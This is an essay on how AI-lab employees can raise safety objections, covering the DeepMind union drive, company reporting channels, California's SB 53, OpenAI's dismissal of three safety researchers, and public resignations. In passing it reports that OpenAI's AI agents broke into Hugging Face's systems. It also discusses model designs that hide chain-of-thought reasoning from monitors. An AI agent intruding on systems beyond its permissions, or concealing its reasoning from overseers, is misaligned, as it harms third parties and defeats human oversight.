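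On 19 May DeepMind's leadership rejected voluntary recognition but offered to continue discussions through Acas, the public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The company called this the standard next step. According to tportal, citing the Guardian, the company told staff by email that the talks could lead within months to a formal vote open to all eligible employees, and that whether they joined a union would not affect how it treated them.

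The talks did not produce an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that Google had left the talks to its personnel and labour relations staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who opposed one. WIRED reported both statements, according to Bot Mutiny. HR NEWS reported that Liguori had resigned by late October and that she said staff should have gone on strike that year.

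At the start of November a different union, Prospect, announced an agreement that lets it speak to Google's employees across the UK, according to Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The agreement came days after new British rules on union access to workplaces took effect, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*. It falls well short of union recognition.

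On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that resolves disputes between employers and unions. The unions asked it to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot whose result would bind Google. The organisers emailed all UK staff the same day and said they expected the vote in the coming months. Bot Mutiny reported that they hope staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy them. WIRED gave no membership figures, so the 98 per cent in May could represent a hundred people or several hundred.

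The ballot had not yet taken place when Steinhorn published her account on 1 December. Neither she nor Bot Mutiny reports a decision by the committee. DeepMind still had no recognised union almost seven months after the first request.

The size of the proposed bargaining unit is also unclear. WIRED put it at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn wrote of 1,200 employees in London. She may have counted the whole office and WIRED only the jobs named in the application. The difference could matter a good deal for safety objections, because a union covering only product staff might not represent some researchers who study the dangers of new models in bargaining.

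Steinhorn reports that the union will win if more people vote yes than no, and that organisers hope for a turnout above 50 per cent. If 601 of 1,200 people voted, 301 yes votes would be enough, which is about a quarter of the unit. Google would still have to bargain with the union, but it might reasonably doubt that the other three-quarters would join a strike.

### Objections and replies

Some critics expect any union to drift towards pay, whatever its founders wanted. The recognition process at DeepMind already pushes in that direction, because the unions formally asked to discuss pay, hours and holidays. Google has also answered a dispute over control with money before, when DeepMind's founders tried to leave in 2017. The Meta organisers in London started with ordinary workplace complaints about monitoring and layoffs. One of them told Bansal that they needed 500 people to sign up. They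 would have had little chance of finding that many at Meta who cared mostly about catastrophic risk.

In reply, Lovely points out that the DeepMind staff did not organise for higher pay. Large technology companies have mostly kept unions out by paying well, so people who join one anyway probably want something else. This may be truer of the founding members than of those who join later. Alexander thinks ordinary workplace concerns can be useful and suggests starting with the automation of researchers' own jobs, which could attract colleagues who have never worried about losing control of AI. A union that recruited members this way would have some obligation to protect their jobs, and it might well choose job security over delaying a release if the two conflicted.

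Staff also disagree about which dangers matter. Liguori thinks that talk of rogue AI lets managers avoid responsibility for military decisions they are making now, according to HR NEWS. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, The Irish Times reported. A union that included both of them would have to decide which problem to threaten a strike over. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American colleagues worry more about extinction than about military contracts. The employee also said that Anthropic's staff trust their chief executive too much to organise readily, though some are interested.

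Many of the DeepMind organisers' colleagues may not want a union. GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal* reports that staff at the video game company in Britain rejected recognition in November 2026 by 1,163 votes to 381, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent. The DeepMind organisers would need fewer than 381 votes on a 50 per cent turnout, but about 560 if turnout were as high as at Rockstar.

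Thomas March, a senior programmer at Rockstar who voted no, wrote that management had never overruled his decisions or ignored his concerns, and that he did not want a union between him and his colleagues. GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 dev defends Rockstar after landslide vote against union deal* also reports the views of former staff who are suing the company over their dismissal. Rockstar does not build frontier AI, and its staff were not voting on weapons contracts. Still, the result shows that skilled people who like their work, as many DeepMind researchers do, can reject a union overwhelmingly.

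Alexander's informal model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a majority. Thirty people who agree about one danger can act without persuading the other thousand. But they speak only for themselves, and an executive can use that as a reason to ignore them.

A developer may also fear that staff representatives will leak its secrets, since they would need to know about unreleased models, test results and perhaps contracts to say anything useful about a release. Disputes over confidentiality can become bitter, as when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), one of them, Mikita Balesni, said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he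 denied.

Alexander cites the case as a reason to organise and says the accusations now seem to be false. That goes further than the public evidence, since OpenAI stands by its account and has not published the details. The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni make a stronger point in their own letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that conduct the company treated as normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal, so colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. A staff organisation could press for written rules on what employees may discuss with outside evaluators, and for a hearing before any dismissal. Clear rules would protect both staff and the company's secrets.

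Secrecy is a more serious problem for Alexander's most ambitious proposal, his reply to the objection that other developers would carry on regardless. In his example, OpenAI's managers want to switch to a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff organisation could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether its members would strike if Anthropic built one. If they said yes, neither company would need to fear the other racing ahead. Alexander thinks such deals would attract less antitrust scrutiny than an agreement between the companies themselves, though he admits that this example may be borderline legal.

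The call would be difficult to make because OpenAI's staff would have to tell people at a competitor what their company was planning to build. OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed of mishandling similar information, if Alexander is right that the leak concerned experiments with looped transformers. The two groups could avoid revealing particular projects by agreeing in advance on general limits, for example that neither will work on a model whose reasoning people cannot inspect.

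*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race? A Conditional Pledge Mechanism* describes a pledge in which researchers would promise to stop work on more capable systems only if a stated condition were met, so nobody would have to take the risk of stopping first. Even before then, governments could see from the number of signatures how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice for a slowdown. Signing the pledge is easier than joining a strike, but nobody can know whether the signatories would stop until the condition is met.

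Neither plan would cover every developer. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer, but hopes that a deal between two unions would give governments a starting point for wider rules. Staff protests led Google to give up the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2019, but the project continued, and Lovely notes that the data company Palantir took over the work.

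How much it matters that a rival could take over the work depends on what the staff wanted. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that even administrative use of Google's models made the killing in Gaza cheaper and faster, and wanted Google's part in it to end. For someone with that aim, Google's withdrawal would achieve something even if a rival stepped in. A researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone gains much less when her own company stops, because another developer's model could do the same harm.

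## The case for company-run channels

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already run channels through which staff can object to decisions, so employees can get a hearing without first starting a union. None of the three has published a full argument for keeping this arrangement, but most of the argument appears in their statements to staff and the press.

The simplest argument is that talking directly is faster. A researcher who can speak to the person deciding on a release may get an answer that afternoon, without first explaining the problem to a representative. When Google declined to recognise the unions at DeepMind, it said it valued its "constructive and direct dialogue" with employees, LBC reported. It also told staff that listening to one another and working together had always been central to its culture, according to tportal.

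In the summer of 2026, for example, Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He sent an outsider's proposal to an internal discussion group that included OpenAI's chief scientist. He says he later discussed his own version with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account published in Hindustan Times. A grievance procedure probably would not have taken him to a board member sooner. But direct dialogue depends on the recipient's goodwill. Alex Turner also wrote directly to his company's leaders, and nobody replied.

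Employers can also argue that people with technical expertise should judge technical disputes. OpenAI (2026) tells staff in its *Raising Concerns Policy* that safety concerns are often best discussed in ordinary research and launch meetings, because evaluating them can be "a high context endeavor". For example, a test may miss a dangerous capability because of how the testers prompted the model or which tools they gave it, and a union official or labour arbitrator would struggle to assess that. But the people who understand a test best are often those who designed it or who want the model released.

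Secrecy limits who may hear an objection. When it announced its policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and cited the importance of its technology to US national security. Anthropic similarly withholds the designs of its models even from outside safety assessors because of the risk of leaks. That risk is a strong reason not to brief a union's national officers on an unreleased model, but a much weaker reason to exclude an elected representative who already works on it.

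A union might also speak for some staff against others, and not everyone at DeepMind wants one. A union has to settle on one bargaining position, whereas staff can raise each objection separately through a company channel, even an unpopular one. Someone with a correct but obscure worry may do better writing to a safety committee than trying to persuade a union to prioritize it. However, if forty people report the same fault separately, they may not know about one another, and only management can see how many there are.

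### The channels as written

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main channel | Raising Concerns Policy | Process for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Code of Conduct and Alphabet Helpline |
| Who receives a report | The compliance team, which may pass it to senior leaders or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer | A manager, personnel, the ethics office or the helpline; the board's audit committee for the most senior executives |
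| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal or outside review | No appeal; staff may go to government agencies | No published appeal on the safety question | Apparently, escalation to the board or regulators if Google misses its deadlines |
| Published figures on use | None known | None known | None known |

OpenAI's policy, revised in January 2026, is the most detailed of the three. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI campaigns for developers to publish such policies and had given OpenAI comments on the previous version.

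Suppose the researcher who wants to delay a release works at OpenAI. She takes her objection to the compliance team or files it anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline the same team manages. Compliance consults experts on the subject and checks whether the right decision-makers have enough information. It may send the objection to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the release is a business decision that the appropriate people have already considered.

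This design suits a company where bad news reaches middle managers but not executives. It helps the researcher much less if the executive in charge has read her analysis and still wants to release the model. OpenAI says the process is not a formal investigation and that some employees may remain dissatisfied. Compliance will tell her when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline and does not provide for written reasons or an appeal.

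OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days, checks that the investigators have no conflict of interest, and normally provides an update within 30 days. The section on safety concerns contains none of these commitments.

Anthropic's best-documented channel is for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously through NAVEX, an outside provider. Anthropic's research partners and evaluators seem able to use the channel too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

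Staff can use the channel only to report breaches of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A researcher could report that Anthropic had skipped a required test, but not that the required tests were poor. Anthropic can also change what counts as a breach by revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The researcher may be able to report poor tests under Anthropic's whistleblowing policy instead. In a survey published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said this policy covers credible safety concerns even where no specific rule has been broken, but it had not published the policy at the time.

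Google had no separate public whistleblowing policy either, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and pointed to its Code of Conduct. In the code, Google tells staff to take concerns to a manager, a personnel representative, the Ethics & Business Integrity office or the helpline. They can notify the audit committee of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, about misconduct by the chief executive, the chief executive's direct reports or senior vice-presidents. Alphabet also opens the helpline to contractors and temporary staff. Anyone who reports anonymously has to check back for questions, because the company cannot contact them.

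Google seems to have written these rules for bribery and harassment, but it said in the survey that its policies also cover safety concerns. It appears to have promised an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may go to the board or to a regulator. That would be the strongest timetable of the three, though a 90-day wait would not help an employee who objects to a release three weeks away.

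Google and Anthropic also told the Future of Life Institute that they have a documented procedure, with a right to appeal, for investigating retaliation. The researcher could appeal if her manager punished her for objecting, but neither company said she could appeal the decision to release the model. All these survey answers come from the companies themselves, and without figures on how often staff use the channels, outsiders cannot tell whether staff trust them.

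### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, a law that took effect in 2026, makes some of these practices compulsory. It applies most heavily to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

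The process is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher tests models for dangerous capabilities, so she should qualify. It is uncertain which other staff do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition could include everybody who works on information security or only part of a safety team. The definition excludes contractors and people whose employment contracts are not under California law, which would rule out most of DeepMind's London staff.

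To qualify, an employee must also believe in good faith that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the objection that Turner and others made to Google's Pentagon contract would probably not qualify.

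The protection from retaliation is strong by American standards. It covers disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate the problem. If the employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter colleagues from reporting.

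A researcher can use the internal channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for her belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone who sincerely reports a hunch may therefore use the channel correctly and still lose her retaliation case. It also calculates that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with revenue in the hundreds of millions. The employee's own lawsuit is a more serious threat to such a company.

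SB 53 doesn't require a company to delay anything while it investigates. If a researcher reports a risk three weeks before a model's release, her first monthly update could arrive after customers have the model, and the directors might not see her report for up to three months. The law makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them about the risk, but it doesn't ensure that they hear about it before the release. The main text of OpenAI's policy mentions neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly reports, though the company must provide both where the law applies.

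From January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about the disclosures the office receives. Disclosures that stay inside a company will still not be counted.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. The dismissals are a hard test for company-run channels because all three had raised concerns through their work and with senior people, much as OpenAI asks its staff to do.

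Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. During the summer, Balesni promoted his proposal against designs that would hide this reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

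Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when METR examined how the company's AI agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July. He argued inside OpenAI that METR might not get enough access, while the vice-president for research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

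On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. According to Balesni, its security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected source and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

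The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had done it, without giving details or putting anything in writing. In the post, which The Indian Express (2026) published in full, he said he believed the real reason was his safety concerns. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Balesni thinks OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety.

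Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the technical staff to remove it, but they never did. According to Financial Express, she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

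OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It says it found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described, and that it never dismisses people for raising concerns. The company also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Its research leaders praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

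OpenAI's policy is consistent with both accounts. It protects good-faith safety concerns and debate, but its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels. The only outside bodies to which staff may always report are public authorities, which do not include METR. An employee could therefore raise a concern, as the policy encourages, and still break its rules on which channels to use and whom to tell.

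OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed, to whom or when, and it did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies they broke, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak, and nobody has publicly identified who was. Proof that the researchers broke a rule would not show why OpenAI fired them, because a company can enforce a rule selectively against people it finds troublesome. Checking for this would require knowing whether other employees had used Signal with outside contacts and kept their jobs.

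The dispute affects colleagues regardless of who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. Because OpenAI has not explained exactly what was prohibited, a cautious employee will also avoid things that are allowed.

### What a grievance procedure would have changed

A rule could have required OpenAI to give each researcher the allegations in writing, let them bring a representative, and allow an appeal to someone outside management who could see the confidential evidence. The Acas Code already recommends much of this to British employers, though it lets another manager hear the appeal.

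Wang's case might have been the quickest to resolve. Records should show whether she had asked for her access to be removed and when she reported the email. Balesni could have shown the reviewer the authorisation he says he received, and the reviewer could have compared it with what he sent. Korbak would have learned which message to METR or Greenblatt was the problem. A representative who saw all three files could have asked why such different allegations led to dismissals at the same hour.

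The appeal could have helped OpenAI as well. If the company has good evidence but cannot publish it, an independent reviewer could confirm that the evidence exists without disclosing it. Staff would have more reason to believe the reviewer than the people who made the decision.

However, companies have an incentive not to give written reasons voluntarily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company told him exactly which action led to his dismissal, and Mowshowitz thinks the explanation made OpenAI look worse. A developer that explains itself only when convenient will probably stay silent in the cases that frighten staff most.

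The procedure would also need a standard for the reviewer to apply. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes, so the company can generally dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An appeal panel that could check only whether OpenAI had followed its own steps might uphold an unfair dismissal. If OpenAI promised to dismiss staff only for just cause, the panel could enforce that standard.

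Even a strong procedure has limits. If the researchers did pass secrets to outsiders, an honest reviewer might well have upheld their dismissal. If they did not, the reviewer could have restored their jobs but could not have made executives trust them with the next sensitive investigation. The ruling also would not have decided whether OpenAI should build models whose reasoning is harder to read. That dispute needs a separate technical review, like those some safety regulators use for dissenting staff.

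The larger benefit would probably have gone to colleagues who kept their jobs. They would have known what the company forbids and that it has to prove an accusation before acting on it. They might then have raised objections sooner, since people usually voice doubts earlier when they know the possible consequences. Most of the evidence on whether this would also make them less likely to quit comes from other occupations.

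### Outside assessors as recipients

The researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. These organisations could also receive staff objections, now that some have people working inside AI developers. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools. KJZZ reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to expand outside evaluators' access. OpenAI then ran a trial in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems.

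An assessor of this kind would address several of the employers' objections to a union. The researcher could take her doubts about the test to someone who understands such tests, has agreed to protect the company's secrets and does not report to her manager. Because the assessor would already be in the building, she could raise those doubts months before a release. If the researcher wanted to stay anonymous, the assessor could examine the problem and report it as an independent finding.

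But assessors depend on the company for access, which may make them reluctant to press an unwelcome point. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from the trial. Under both arrangements the company decides whether to release the model, and neither is known to require it to answer an objection that an assessor passes on. Assessors also need good relations with management to do their main job, so they would find it hard to defend an employee management wants to dismiss.

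The law gives little protection to staff who raise concerns with outside assessors. SB 53 does not list assessors among the people to whom a covered employee can make a protected disclosure, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that evaluation organisations have no protection from retaliation either. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) adds that US states do not consistently protect people who raise risks as a routine part of their jobs. An employee like Korbak, whose job is to talk to assessors, might need that protection more than most.

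A developer could close part of this gap by contract. The contract could let any employee take a safety objection to an assessor without asking permission, specify which messaging system to use, and give the assessor the right to take the objection to a board committee before the release. The developer would also have to decide what the assessor may see. Balesni and Korbak's objection at OpenAI was about model architectures, which Anthropic keeps from METR. Under that rule, an assessor could have heard their objection but might not have been able to judge whether it was right.

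## The case for leaving or speaking outside the company

Union organisers and employers both want a researcher who objects to a release to keep her job. Others think she should resign and say why in public, or at least take her objection outside the company while she still works there.

The first argument for leaving is that an employee who believes her company is building something that could kill people is helping to build it, whatever she says in meetings. Even a safety tester makes a release easier to defend, because the company can point to her tests. Her objections may also achieve nothing. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) recounts how Alex Turner spent months urging tighter restrictions inside Google DeepMind. Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway. A resignation reaches people the company does not control and shows them that someone who saw the work up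 close gave up a job to warn them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

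Coxon also gave up money to say it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, Anthropic went public on 19 November, so he would have owned shares in time for the listing. Economists call this a costly signal, because somebody who only wanted attention would probably have waited until November. He has since pledged to donate his equity, which presumably dates from his time at OpenAI.

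Many of his colleagues already agreed with him. One Anthropic employee wrote that he had simply made their group chat public, The Irish Times reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In a post that Fortune (2026) also covered, Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligent system. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch, then still at DeepMind, said he feared that AI would kill everyone.

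Staff at several companies also urged their executives to pause development. Sam Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis added his support.

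Coxon's resignation came before Amodei's essay but did not necessarily cause it. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had been meeting to discuss their fears since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei may well have started writing before Coxon left. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes Coxon as the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people voice an opinion they already hold once they see others doing so. That account is plausible. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told The New York Times (in a report republished by The Irish Times) that people had long kept quiet for fear of sounding too extreme.

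How much the companies changed their behaviour is less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models by 19 November, though they may have begun training them before September. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Amodei later published a second essay that sets out what he wants from legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

Other resignations have told the public less. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called Mrinank Sharma's letter of February 2026 "painfully devoid of specifics", and wrote that people who leave often use such letters to clear their own names or advertise a new venture. Public resignations may also have less effect as they become more common. David Robinson admitted at the start of his essay on leaving OpenAI that such resignations had become "something of a cliché", but he had worked on the company's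 safety reports and could describe from experience how it handled safety at each launch.

### The dispute over "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander, who later that autumn urged AI staff to organise, thought that too many people were telling them to quit. In "Against SURA", a post on the forum LessWrong, he called this view SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Under SURA, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop building advanced AI even if it expects its rivals to continue. Worried employees should quit whatever their role, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI without waiting for others, such as China, to do the same.

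Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks humanity's best chance of survival is Plan C, in which the more careful companies reach dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Plan C needs people inside those companies who understand the danger. If they all resign to campaign for a pause and the campaign fails, the companies will carry on without them.

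Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some mixture of four claims: that nobody is likely to make AI safe during a race, that taking part in the race is wrong whatever the consequences, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. He especially doubts the last claim, and argues that SURA could harm even Plan A's prospects.

Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may never come and considers this Alexander's best point. But while he thinks a mass exodus could damage Plan C, he expects a few more resignations to help even Plan C, though he is not certain. He also thinks the burden of proof falls on those who stay, because anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

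Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues against Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He says any developer that believes its own intentions are good can use the same reasoning to justify speeding up, so if all developers followed it, they would all race. He also uses Alexander's own earlier writing against him, citing his argument that people should prefer methods that work better for whoever is right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence.

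Alexander answered that racing was neither his first choice nor his second. Pace (2026), who strongly disagrees with him, reports in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* that Alexander would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to arrange a pause.

The two sides argue mostly about companies and countries, but an individual employee's decision depends heavily on their job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so leaving ended his contribution to what he feared. A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities contributes less to it, and her departure removes a check. The case for leaving is therefore much stronger for him than for her, and advice to quit regardless of role overlooks this difference.

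The effect of a resignation also depends on whom the company can hire instead. If it quickly finds someone equally skilled and less worried, the resignation does not slow the work. Union organisers say that top AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable, and they treat this as a reason to stay and bargain. If they are right, a top researcher's resignation would also do more to slow the work.

### Who would object next time

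The main objection to the case for leaving is Hirschman's argument that if the people who care most leave first, there will be less resistance to the next bad decision.

Suppose 20 people at a developer see the test results before each release. Five worry a good deal about safety, and each has a 30 per cent chance of objecting to a risky release. The other 15 each have a 3 per cent chance. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.7⁵ × 0.97¹⁵, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that somebody does is 89 per cent. The table shows what happens if worried staff leave and the company replaces them with less worried people. The last column shows how likely each less worried person would have to be to object for the overall chance to return to 89 per cent.

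| | Worried staff | Less worried staff | Chance that somebody objects | Average number of objectors | Chance each less worried person would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 5 | 15 | 89% | 1.95 | 3% (as now) |
| Two worried staff leave | 3 | 17 | 80% | 1.41 | 6.7% |
| All five leave | 0 | 20 | 46% | 0.60 | 10.6% |

Two departures reduce the chance that anyone speaks up fairly little, but losing all five roughly halves it. The effect on colleagues could outweigh this loss. If the first two departures made the less worried staff a little more than twice as likely to object, the chance of an objection would be as high as before. Coxon's resignation seems to have had some effect of this kind, since people who kept their jobs began to speak publicly. A resignation that ended in a lawsuit could easily frighten colleagues instead.

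The reply also depends on managers listening. If they change a release one time in twenty when somebody objects, two departures lower the chance of a change by only half a percentage point per release. If they change it half the time, the loss is about five points. A researcher whose emails went unanswered will reasonably think her company's rate is closer to one in twenty. But the loss recurs with every release, and her resignation will probably make news only once.

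### Contracts that keep former staff quiet

The public can learn from a resignation only if the person is free to explain it. Former employees who obey a non-disparagement clause cannot voice their objections, so outsiders cannot tell whether a silent one is content or afraid to speak. Praise for a former employer also means less if the contract forbids criticism.

In 2024 OpenAI required departing staff to sign such a clause or lose vested equity, according to *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from that year. Coxon gave up shares he had not yet earned, but these employees stood to lose pay they had already earned, which could be most of a long-serving researcher's savings. Few people would risk that much to speak, however serious their concerns. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024, after they became public.

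Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. In a statement on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a LessWrong discussion page, the company said that nobody had risked losing vested equity for criticising it. It also said that it had begun removing the terms because they conflicted with its mission, and that people who had signed them were free to disclose that they had.

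Google DeepMind's clause in Britain lasted for life. Sofia Liguori told the BBC about it on 21 October 2026, when she explained her resignation. On the same day Kirsch, who had also left, posted wording from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it banned all criticism for ever and made no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. He had already challenged the clause from inside the company with a formal protected disclosure in September, and he says nothing changed.

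Liguori's interview prompted current staff in Britain to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive replied that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban on criticism ends when they leave. Staff wanted the company to delete the clause from existing contracts too, as NDTV reported, citing The Washington Post.

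Google did not amend its older contracts at the time. A researcher who had joined in 2024 still had a contract that banned criticism for life, with only an internal assurance that the company would not enforce the ban after she left. A new hire could criticise Google after leaving but not while working there. Steinhorn reports that by 1 December the company was looking into amending the older contracts.

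Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, such a clause cannot block a protected disclosure. A former DeepMind employee could rely on this if she published information showing that Google had broken a safety law. But if she wrote, as Coxon did, that leading companies were behaving irresponsibly, a court might treat her statement as an opinion rather than a disclosure, and she would then depend on Google's promise. One employee who doubted that the clause was enforceable told The Washington Post that its purpose must then be to intimidate people.

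The episode supports the case for speaking outside the company. Kirsch's internal disclosure produced no visible result in several weeks, whereas Google responded nine days after he and Liguori went public. Publicity may not have been the only cause, since Google has not said when it began revising its terms for new hires. Current staff, who had learned of the clause from a former employee, also played a part by pressing the company about it, and the executive was responding to their discussion.

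### How staff representatives could help people leave

People who favour leaving could still want a union or staff council, for example to negotiate freedom to speak. Representatives could ask Google to remove the lifetime clause from every existing contract, and ask any developer to promise in writing that vested shares will never depend on silence. A company might concede these terms more readily than control over a military contract, because it would not have to give up any business.

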